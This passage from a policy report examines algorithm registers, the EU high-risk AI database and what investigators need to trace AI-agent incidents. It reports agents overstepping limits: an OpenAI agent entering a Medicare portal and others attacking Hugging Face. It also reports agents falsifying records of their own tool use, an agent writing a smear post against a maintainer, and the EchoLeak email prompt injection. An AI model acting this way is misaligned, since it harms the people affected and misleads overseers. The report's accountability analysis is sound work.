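The refusal to list suppliers is easier to defend, because no register could be expected to contain every contract and planned meeting. But when a company announces that its agent has a dangerous fault, somebody has to find every public body that runs it. A government that can't search its files by company would have to ask each department in turn. If organisations reliably filled in a supplier field, a register could list those bodies at once.

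### Who uses the registers

The Dutch interior ministry commissioned a study of the register's users a few months after the launch. The study, ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), drew on 43 interviews with 50 people in May and June 2023. Eight interviews were with regulators and eight with specialists, but only four were with ordinary citizens and two with journalists. The researcher watched people click through the website and asked what they wanted from it.

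Most of them liked the idea more than the result. Twenty-seven said they were pleased with the initiative, but 31 thought its goals and audiences were unclear and that it wasn't achieving any of its possible goals. Twenty-eight didn't yet find it useful for themselves as citizens. Twenty-four worried about the low number of algorithms, and 18 about empty fields.

Some of the complaints bear directly on tracing. People wanted an easier way to search by organisation, because someone with a problem usually knows which organisation they are dealing with but not what its algorithm is called. Many also wanted to see how a description had changed over time. Eight wanted every government decision letter to refer to the specific algorithm behind it, and this reference would serve as an identifier. Twenty people questioned whether single algorithms were the right unit, and wondered if the register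 should describe the whole chain of decisions.

The interviews took place when the register was small, and the government has since improved the search function and made contact details compulsory. A researcher also showed people the site, so their reactions are weak evidence of how often anyone visits it unprompted.

Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a later study, *Algorithm Registers*, based on interviews with 27 people from Dutch public organisations, oversight authorities and civil-society groups, and an analysis of 33 policy documents. The watchdogs and authorities did not find the registers useful. Their opinion should count for more here than the general public's, because they are the readers most like an incident investigator. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for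 the organisations that fill them in.

Even when a register's entries are poor, watchdogs can still look for what is missing from it, as Bits of Freedom did.

### Whether registration improves an organisation's own records

The "meaningful" half of Nieuwenhuizen's conclusion refers to a possible disciplining effect, in which an organisation that has to describe its algorithms in public starts to manage them more responsibly. Some of ICTU's interviewees also said that registering made organisations more aware of what they were using.

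In Britain, the Government Digital Service asked each organisation to map all the systems covered by the mandate before writing any records, and each department has a named person who coordinates the work. The Dutch agriculture ministry similarly planned to select and categorise the algorithms before writing, checking and publishing the descriptions, according to its letter to the Tweede Kamer. Most British teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, so the harder work is probably finding out what the organisation runs and who knows about it.

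The evidence for the effect is still weak, since it comes mainly from interviews and government plans. The Scottish reply of October 2025 is a counterexample. A register had existed for two and a half years, but the government still couldn't identify at reasonable cost which tools its departments used.

Sceptics argue that organisations register harmless systems and keep quiet about the sensitive ones. Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations do disclose selectively. Seven of ICTU's interviewees wondered why anyone would voluntarily publish a sensitive algorithm, since doing so would probably bring criticism and extra questions. British police forces, which are exempt from the mandate, had submitted only two records in total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request.

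Organisations classed almost half of the entries in the Dutch register as impactful or high-risk, so the claim that only harmless systems appear is false if taken literally. A large share of simple algorithms doesn't prove concealment, since a city that registers everything will also have many of them. A proper test of the sceptics' view would compare coverage of sensitive systems with coverage of harmless ones. Sensitive algorithms are missing from the entries of Breda and Tilburg, which fits the sceptics' view, but two cities are too few to establish a pattern.

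Both views could be right, since an organisation might put its internal records in order because of the register and then publish only what it is comfortable disclosing. In any case, the Dutch interior ministry expects internal registers to contain more than the public one, such as who is responsible for an algorithm. An investigator who can demand documents may find the internal register more useful.

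## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The Dutch, British and Scottish registers cover only public bodies. The EU AI Act also requires private companies to register AI systems that it classes as high-risk, in a central database that the European Commission must build. These systems include software that sorts job applications or decides who receives a welfare benefit. The database isn't running yet, but the Act already specifies who must register and what they must record.

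### Who must register

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 49* requires a developer to register itself and its high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service. The rule covers the areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. It doesn't cover AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

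A developer may conclude that a system in one of these areas is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must register that system too.

Public authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, must register their use of a high-risk system before they start using it. Under Article 26 of the Act, an authority that finds a system missing from the database may not use it. A developer that wants government customers therefore has a commercial reason to register.

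Private deployers have no such duty. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, entitles them to register voluntarily, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But under the European Commission's *Article 71*, which covers who enters the data, the only deployers with a section to fill in are public authorities and those acting for them. Few companies are likely to volunteer.

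Systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity, go into national registers instead. An investigator who didn't know where a developer had registered such a system might have to ask all 27 member states.

### What the entries contain

Annex VIII of the Act lists the fields. Section A is for developers of high-risk systems, Section B for developers who consider their system exempt, and Section C for public authorities that use a high-risk system. The table follows the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

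| Field | Section A | Section B | Section C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and contact details | Developer | Developer | Deployer |
| Person submitting on their behalf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's authorised representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade name and any additional reference | Yes | Yes | Through a link to the developer's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes, with the components and functions supported | Yes | No |
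| Data used and basic operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Status (on the market, in service, withdrawn, recalled) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety certificate: details and scanned copy | Where applicable | No | No |
| Member states where the system is available | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration that the system meets EU rules | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, with exceptions for policing and migration | No | No |
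| Web address for more information | Optional | No | No |
| Condition that justifies the exemption | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of the fundamental rights assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Summary of the data protection assessment | No | No | Where applicable |

An investigator could learn the deployer's name from Section C, but only if the deployer is a public authority or works for one.

No section of the annex has a field for the underlying model or its version. The closest field asks for "any additional unambiguous reference" meant to make the system traceable. The developer chooses the form of this reference, and an entry with only a trade name seems to be allowed. A careful developer might enter "version 4.2" for a hiring agent, but if another company supplies the model, that company could update it while the product remained at 4.2. Every customer would also share the same reference.

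Annex IV of the Act requires developers to record the version of the system and of relevant software in the technical documentation, which is separate from the database. Article 18 requires them to keep this documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand to see it. A regulator could therefore use a database entry to find the developer and then ask for the version, but a victim would have only the entry.

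An agent's configuration is harder to recover. If a developer sells an agent with a fixed set of tools, the instructions for use may describe them. Annex VIII does not cover what the deployer changed afterwards, such as the agent's instructions, the accounts it can reach or the amount it may spend. Public authorities don't have to record these settings either.

Developers and public deployers must keep their entries up to date, but neither the annex nor Article 71 requires the database to preserve old versions. Section C also does not include the dates when an authority started or stopped using a system.

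Under Annex IX of the Act, a developer that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before launch must register the test under a unique number and name the deployers involved, including private ones. Neither requirement applies once the system is on sale.

Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so somebody harmed by a police system couldn't look it up. These entries include the names of the developer and deployer and the system's trade name, reference, purpose and status, but omit the data used, the operating logic, the instructions for use and both impact assessments. An investigator with access would therefore lose little, apart from whatever the instructions revealed about configuration.

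### Products and deployments

Most of the database will be a register of products. A Section A entry is like the single approval a car maker gets for a new model, however many cars it sells. Tracing incidents requires a register of deployments, in which each entry describes one organisation's use of a product, including the settings for that use. Such an entry would be like the licensing office's file on a particular car.

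Suppose 1,000 private employers use the same hiring agent, which sorts applications and checks degrees on university websites. One employer's agent floods a university's site with requests. The university recognises the product from the form of the requests and looks it up in the database. The entry lists the developer's contact details, the product's purpose and the countries where it is on sale, which is little more than a web search for the product's name would turn up. Any of the 1,000 employers could still be the source.

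If 40 public authorities also used the agent, the database would list them as deployers. Assuming that all 1,040 deployers were equally likely to have caused the flood, the university would have about a 4 percent chance of finding the responsible one among those 40.

The best defence of the EU's design is that the developer knows its customers. If it runs the agent on its own servers, it can probably find the employer responsible, and a regulator can order it to look. One entry also takes much less work to maintain than 1,000. Relying on the developer could work well for the occasional serious case, but less well if customers run the agent on their own machines or the developer has gone out of business. Each trace also depends on a company that may itself be at fault.

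### When an agent needs an entry

The refund agent from the courier example wouldn't need an entry. It can send money and take down a website, but handling refunds isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. The test is the developer's intended purpose for the system. The software's capabilities matter only indirectly, and human supervision doesn't affect whether that purpose is on the list.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent, such as one that can both book travel and write software, can fall under the duty even if its developer has none of the listed uses in mind. The system counts as high-risk if the developer presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is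 not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. An advertisement that showed the agent ranking job applicants, for example, would presumably invalidate the exclusion.

The developer of such an agent can therefore either comply with the high-risk rules or exclude the listed uses wherever it describes the product. Exclusion looks cheaper, so many developers will probably choose it.

An employer might then use the agent for hiring anyway. By changing the agent's purpose, the employer can take on the developer's legal duties, including registration, which is one way a private deployer could end up in the database. The original developer may owe the employer little help. Under Article 25, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the developer must normally hand over technical documentation and explain known failures, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its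 product into a high-risk system. The employer would be responsible for an entry about an agent whose model version it might not know, and would have to rely on its supplier contracts to find out.

Under the draft, the European Commission would also classify several linked agents as a single system if they serve one high-risk purpose, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. However, a single entry for the combined system may not help an investigator work out which of the agents acted.

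The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

Classifying systems by purpose makes sense for a law meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. It is a poor way to choose which agents should be traceable, because the damage an agent can do by accident depends heavily on its permissions. A hiring tool that only organizes files may need an entry as an exempt system, while an agent with access to a company's bank account may not need one.

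### The prototype and the new dates

The European Commission will open the database only in the second half of 2027, as Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. A prototype was online in August 2026, and the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, which appear to be test data. One is a medical imaging tool filed under employment, and the names on the Commission's *Providers* page include "AI Bias Provider" and "High Risk Test CY".

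The finished database may give each system its own number, as the prototype does (HRAIS-249758, for example), although Annex VIII doesn't require one. If agents or incident reports carried this number, investigators could use it to identify the product, but not the deployment. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must prove their identity before registering, which should make false names harder to use.

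The European Commission's *Deployments* page is less promising. Six of the 15 deployments on its first screen are of one invented product, "VisionAI 3000", and nothing describes how each deployer set it up. A deployment's status also seems to come from the product's entry. A recalled chatbot appears as "Recalled" under its deployer, which does not show whether the deployer stopped using it.

Because private deployers don't have to register, even the finished database won't provide the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" that the European Commission promises on the database's home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

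Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But it delayed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth. That duty therefore formally applied from 2 August 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records. Henning noted that companies might still have had to register by that date.

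In practice they could hardly have done so, because there was no working database. The rules that define a high-risk system have also been postponed, so until December 2027 it's hard to see which systems the duty could cover. The better reading is that registration starts then too, though the text would be clearer had lawmakers moved both dates.

The Omnibus may also keep some systems out of the database for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new rules start, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a hiring agent launched for private employers in November 2027 might never need an entry. When the delay was a proposal, the European Parliament member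 Sergey Lagodinsky warned that it gave companies an incentive to launch risky systems early, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Developers change their agents often, so many agents may lose the exemption quickly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's underlying AI model counts as a change of design.

The content of the entries changed less than the Commission had wanted. It had proposed ending registration for systems that their developers consider exempt. Parliament and the member states rejected this and agreed on a shorter form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The adopted law removes two fields from Section B. Judging by the original wording in Statewatch's *Annex II*, these were a summary of the reasons for the exemption and the list of member states where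 the system is available. The summary has little to do with tracing, but without the list, a Portuguese regulator can't pick out the exempt systems available in Portugal. Article 49 still refers to the deleted list in its rules for the restricted section, probably by mistake.

### Logs and incident reports

The Act's other tools could help more with tracing than the database, at least for high-risk systems. The Omnibus changed only the starting dates of the articles on logging and log retention.

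The automatic logs that Article 12 requires must help people recognise risky situations and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the developer decides what is relevant, so a log could comply without the model version or the number of the running copy.

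Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). This is much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025, so a victim who needed six weeks to work out what had happened would still be within the period. But the rule covers only logs "under their control", and the company that runs the model may hold some of the most useful ones. That company may be neither the developer of the high-risk system nor its deployer.

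The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to retain any data it needs to check whether they have complied with the Act. The Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The refund product runs on another company's model, so it would normally fall to national authorities.

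Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. Developers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must tell the developer about serious incidents immediately. The developer must then investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This restriction is the closest the Act comes to preserving the system's configuration at the time of the harm.

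The duty to report serious incidents has a high threshold, however. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A university website that was down for one night probably wouldn't qualify. The duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

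None of these articles requires a log or an incident report to cite the database entry. The only such link Annex VIII requires is from a public authority's entry to the developer's entry, by web address. Authorities would have to match a report to an entry by the names of the product and its developer, which may be easy for one report but unreliable for a search across hundreds. The Commission has published a draft template for incident reports, and adding a compulsory field for the HRAIS number would create almost no extra work for developers.

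## What investigators of agent incidents need to know

Investigators of agent incidents have had no agent registry to consult. The points where they got stuck or needed months to find an answer are a good guide to what a registry entry should contain.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website for health spending figures, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was running for internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so OpenAI was both its developer and its deployer. Nothing suggests that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed at the time. The dates below come mainly from documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information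 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Days after the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable |
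| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know |
| 23 September | 96 | The prime minister announces the breach |

Most of the delay came before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was an incident to trace. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after a more serious incident in July. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company then waited another four weeks because it wanted to give the government a full account.

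A registry would not have shortened OpenAI's search. It could have helped if Services Australia had spotted the odd requests in June and those requests had carried an identifier, because the registry entry would have named OpenAI and given a contact. But a registry limited to agents in use by customers would have had no entry for this agent.

By late September the deployer was known, but people still disagreed about what the agent had done. The prime minister said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the website sent visitors to a section that needed no login, so the agent may simply have followed the site's own directions. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described something more serious, saying that the model had found a way to make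 the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could probably settle the dispute in a way that no registry entry could.

### Agents without a known deployer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent behind the account searched Shambaugh's past work, wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, and replied with a link to the post.

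Shambaugh therefore learned of the attack from the agent, but did not learn whose agent it was. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed crustacean emoji on the account's profile and concluded that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program with a lobster theme. Anybody can download OpenClaw and connect it to a model of their choice, so this did not reveal who had deployed the agent or which model it used. The agent was still active and nobody had claimed it when The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a later post by Shambaugh titled "The Operator Came Forward". Identification thus came from the deployer's decision to speak up, which Shambaugh could not have counted on.

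This is the incident in which a registry entry would have helped most. The account name already tied the code, the reply and the blog post to one agent, so only a record linking that name to a person who could switch the agent off was missing. GitHub presumably had an email address for the account, but a volunteer maintainer cannot make GitHub disclose it. For the registry record to exist, however, a private person running free software would have had to register.

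When many agents act at once, outsiders can look for habits they share. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used the public records of a service that scans web addresses to identify attempts to break into three data providers in May and June. It linked two of these, including one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. It could not link the third, on a university library in New Mexico, to that group as directly. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have used similar clues. One had his own agent search published data for odd names and phrases that the agents reused, and his group says it has traced likely agent activity to at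 least 14 websites.

Tracing agents can be quick. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky et al., 2026) traced a large group of agents to the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent, and was published six days after the last activity it described. Some of the agents had called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, but the investigators think this was probably wrong. An agent's statement about its own model is therefore weak evidence, so a log should take the model version from the system that runs the model.

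Matching an agent's habits can at best identify a probable company, not the exact model version or configuration. It also requires a lot of activity to compare, and a single shop's refund agent would leave much less. Even the source of a large pattern can remain unidentified. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a set of newspaper searches with the note "Model and operator unknown".

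### Known deployers

In some incidents, it is already clear whose agent was involved. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent, Anthropic's Claude inside a small program that let it run commands, to find a computer on his home network and log in to it. He walked away and forgot about the agent, which went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris was the deployer, user and victim, so only the configuration remained to be explained, especially why the agent had permission to alter the system when its task was only to connect. He could look that up himself. A registry entry would have been more useful to other people, if it let them see how many agents had similar permissions.

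Outsiders can't look up the configuration of a commercial product. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, send out confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. They reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues use this flaw, known as EchoLeak, as their case study. The product and its developer were publicly known, but the public descriptions don't explain how Copilot filtered incoming text, or whether the model treated the hidden commands as a user's request or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the fix was adequate.

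A customer's security staff could have learned from a registry entry that the agent read mail from strangers and could also reach confidential files, the combination the attack relied on. A dated version number would have let them check whether their copy predated the fix. The entry would not have contained the filter's design, which could help an attacker.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a harder case because the deployer was the victim. Thieves took $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026 after months of preparation (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Binance's account, the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools. Binance gave this account within five days. It has since rebuilt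 systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also describes the company's own tools as part of the attack.

A registry entry for the hijacked tool would have correctly named Binance as its deployer, but anyone who assumed the deployer was the culprit would have accused the victim. Still, if the tool had attacked another company, that company would have known from the entry whom to call to stop it. A list of the tool's permissions would also have given investigators an early idea of what the thieves could reach through it. Investigators would have needed logs of what the tool received to find out who gave it orders.

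### Information for an investigation

Ezell and colleagues sort what investigators need into three categories: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. For each category, they distinguish what every incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Category | In every incident report | Kept for investigators |
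|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with personal data removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, a history of changes, the surrounding code and, in serious cases, supervised access to the model |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, data within reach, login requirements | Each use and its result, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after |

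The settings in the middle row include the random seed, a number that fixes the model's otherwise random choices. Without it, an investigator who re-runs an incident on the right model may still get different behaviour.

Some of this information is available only from the deployer or user. A developer may not know which accounts a shop's refund agent can access, or which software is installed on the shop's computer. Even a full log can lack details an investigator needs. If an agent uses a web browser and the log consists of screenshots, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent or its user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

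The framework borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Its only full case study is EchoLeak, which the researchers studied using only the public record, so the framework is better for listing plausible needs than for showing which ones matter most. Sidhu and colleagues add that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, because someone has to analyse them. They distinguish reconstructing a single incident from looking for patterns across many. Finding patterns depends heavily on knowing the exact model version.

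Public incident databases record much less. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, and Ezell and colleagues found that their entries lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The AI Incident Database classifies incidents by features such as the industry, the type of harm and whether the system was still in development. These categories are enough for counting incidents but offer little help in tracing one.

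The OECD also defines incidents by the harm they cause, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to one of these harms is a "hazard", and EchoLeak seems to be one. This is a sensible way to decide which events deserve attention, but a scheme built on it can classify the Medicare breach without recording which model was involved.

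OpenAI's feedback form lets users who report a problem include the conversation's number, which is more useful for tracing than any of these categories because OpenAI can use it to find the matching log. Only participants in the conversation have that number, so Shambaugh could not have supplied it, and neither could a courier whose tracking page had gone down. Outsiders would need an identifier attached to the agent's acts.

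### Contents of an activity log

For the invented refund agent that flooded the courier, one record in the log might look like this.

| Field | Example | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07.310 UTC | Matches the act to the courier's server records |
| Instance | refund-07 | Distinguishes this copy from the other nineteen |
| Configuration reference | settings 42 | Points to the instructions, tools and permissions then in force |
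| Model version | The exact version, as reported by the system running it | Shows which model to re-run |
| Input | The customer's message and the courier's last reply | Shows whether outside text set off the act |
| Tool call | Request for the tracking page, attempt 3,118 | Records what the agent did |
| Result | No answer after five seconds | Records what came back |
| Output | "I will check again" | Records what the model wrote |

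The configuration reference keeps the log manageable because the shop stores its settings once, under the number 42, and each record repeats only that number. If the shop changes the agent's instructions, later records use the number 43.

Every recorded time needs a time zone. The tabled documents date the Medicare breach to 19 June, while the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page gives 18 June. Both can be right, because between four and five in the morning in Canberra it is the previous evening in UTC, the international reference time. An investigator who searched a server's records for the wrong day would not find the breach.

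The most detailed public test of such logs followed the July 2026 incident that prompted OpenAI's review. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. It later let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results.

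The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They established that roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. But OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because the agents were taking a hacking test. Someone who knew only the name GPT-5.6 Sol would have wrongly assumed that the filters were on.

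Even with this access, the logs had serious gaps. Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In over 7 percent of transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some records of their own tool use, though the cases METR found were all small and obvious.

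A log of an agent's actions should therefore come from software that the agent can't influence, and investigators should compare it with the records of the services the agent used. For example, they can check a refund agent's log against the payment company's list of refunds. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output.

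The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Recording time, instance and tool in separate fields would let investigators do more of the searching with ordinary software.

### Keeping logs outside the registry

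Sending all these logs to the registry would be impractical because of their volume. METR describes transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Assuming three million tokens and four characters per token, one transcript takes up about 12 megabytes. The entire Dutch Algorithm Register, with 1,450 entries at an assumed 10 kilobytes each, would take up about 15 megabytes.

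Privacy is a stronger objection to storing logs centrally than cost, since storage is cheap. The refund agent's log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. A central store of such logs from every deployer would attract thieves, and most of its contents would never matter to an investigation. Logs and registry entries also change at different speeds, since a busy agent adds to its log every second, while its registry entry needs correcting only when the deployer changes something.

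The drawback is that the evidence stays with a party that may be at fault. OpenAI held the logs of the Medicare breach, and outsiders could only compare its description with archived web pages. A deployer facing a large claim might be tempted to edit its logs.

Tamper-evident storage makes such editing detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. If anyone changes a single character of the text, the code comes out completely different. The logging software computes a code for each new record from the record itself and the code before it:

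code(n) = hash(record n, code(n − 1))

If the shop later alters record 500, code 500 and every code after it will no longer match. The shop could recompute all of them, however, so it must regularly send its latest code to someone else, such as the registry. One 32-byte code an hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year, and nobody can read the customers' messages from the codes. An investigator who obtains the log can recompute the codes and compare them with those the registry holds.

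This method also lets the shop erase an old customer message but keep its code, so investigators can still check the records that follow. But the shop could rewrite anything logged since it last sent a code to the registry. The codes also can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, so the falsified records in the Hugging Face case would have passed the check. A deployer can still destroy the whole log, but the registry's codes would then prove that the log had existed, which might be enough for a regulator to impose a penalty.

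### Log details in the registry entry

The registry should record who keeps an agent's logs, for how long, and how an investigator can request them, but it should not hold the logs themselves. Several organizations may keep logs for the same agent. For the refund agent, the shop might keep the customers' messages for 180 days, the product's developer might keep the tool calls for 90 days, and the company that runs the model might keep the model's inputs and outputs for 30 days. An investigator who could see these periods would write to the model company first, because its logs would be deleted soonest. If a company has agreed to store nothing, the registry should record that too, so that nobody spends weeks asking for logs that were never kept.

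The Medicare dates suggest that keeping logs for 30 days is too short. OpenAI's team had documented the breach only by day 54, and the victim received the email on day 83. The six-month minimum that EU law sets for high-risk systems would have covered both, but not the earliest activity that Cable and colleagues describe with some confidence, which took place on 6 March 2026, 201 days before they published their evidence on 23 September. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as those with access to accounts for online purchases. By that standard, the refund agent's logs should be kept longer than those of an agent that only summarises documents.

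The contact must be one that somebody reads. OpenAI sent its warning to an address that Services Australia had set up for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff saw it in a daily check. An investigator could lose the logs if a delay like that fell at the end of the retention period. The entry should also explain how to ask a keeper to suspend deletion, and the keeper should do so as soon as the request arrives, even if deciding whether the investigator may see the logs takes weeks.

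## Linking an act to a registered agent

A harmed party starts with the traces the agent left. An email includes a sender's address, and a payment includes an account. A web request includes a network address, which often belongs to a cloud company, and a line of text naming the software that sent it, which any program can copy. These traces may not lead to the agent's registry entry, even if that entry is complete and accurate.

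To link an act to an entry, a victim must be able to use the evidence they already hold to find the one entry that describes the agent responsible. Good coverage doesn't make this possible. If every shop's refund agent had an entry, the courier would have a longer list to search but still couldn't tell which shop had sent the requests. In the invented example, victims can link 70 percent of registered agents' acts to an entry, so 329 in 1,000 acts are traceable. If they could link only one in thirty, about 16 in 1,000 would be.

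Ordinary evidence is sometimes enough. If the refund agent writes from the shop's own email domain, the domain identifies the deployer. But Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explain why common identifiers often fall short. An access token, a secret code that lets a program use an online service, identifies its holder only to that service, so it can't link one agent's acts across services. A network address can change, and many users may share it.

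### What an identifier could carry

Chan and colleagues, who proposed agent cards in a 2024 paper, leave open how specific an identifier should be. It could point to a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved, and only the first kind would help the courier. The card linked to the identifier could list the agent's goal, tools and permissions, whether a person or another agent started it, and the companies that built it and supplied its computing power. They suggest asking for more detail when the activity is riskier, because a fuller card takes more work to compile and reveals more about the user.

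Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *IDs for AI Systems* for identifying each instance, by which they mean roughly one user's chat session. Their identifier has two parts, and one copy of the refund agent might have "refunds-3:refund-07". The first part is the same for every copy and changes if the underlying model changes, while the second is unique to that copy. Someone with the identifier could look up the system's documentation, a list of earlier incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that started this one or were started by it.

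In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services, and each service reports the same identifier to the deployer. The deployer can then see that all the complaints concern one agent and shut it down. If a service cancelled the agent's access token instead, that would stop the agent only on that service. In another scenario, about scam phone calls, the paper concedes that the police could probably find the culprit through internet providers' records anyway, though the identifier would save time.

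*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes an identifier that could hold other information, including certificates of facts about the agent, such as which tools it can reach, and a link to a legally accountable person or company. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find the agent, its certificates and the responsible party. The paper also proposes separate channels for agent traffic, so that a service could block agents during an incident without shutting out people.

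These are designs, illustrated with hypothetical cases. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether such identifiers would be practical at scale.

### How a signed identifier works

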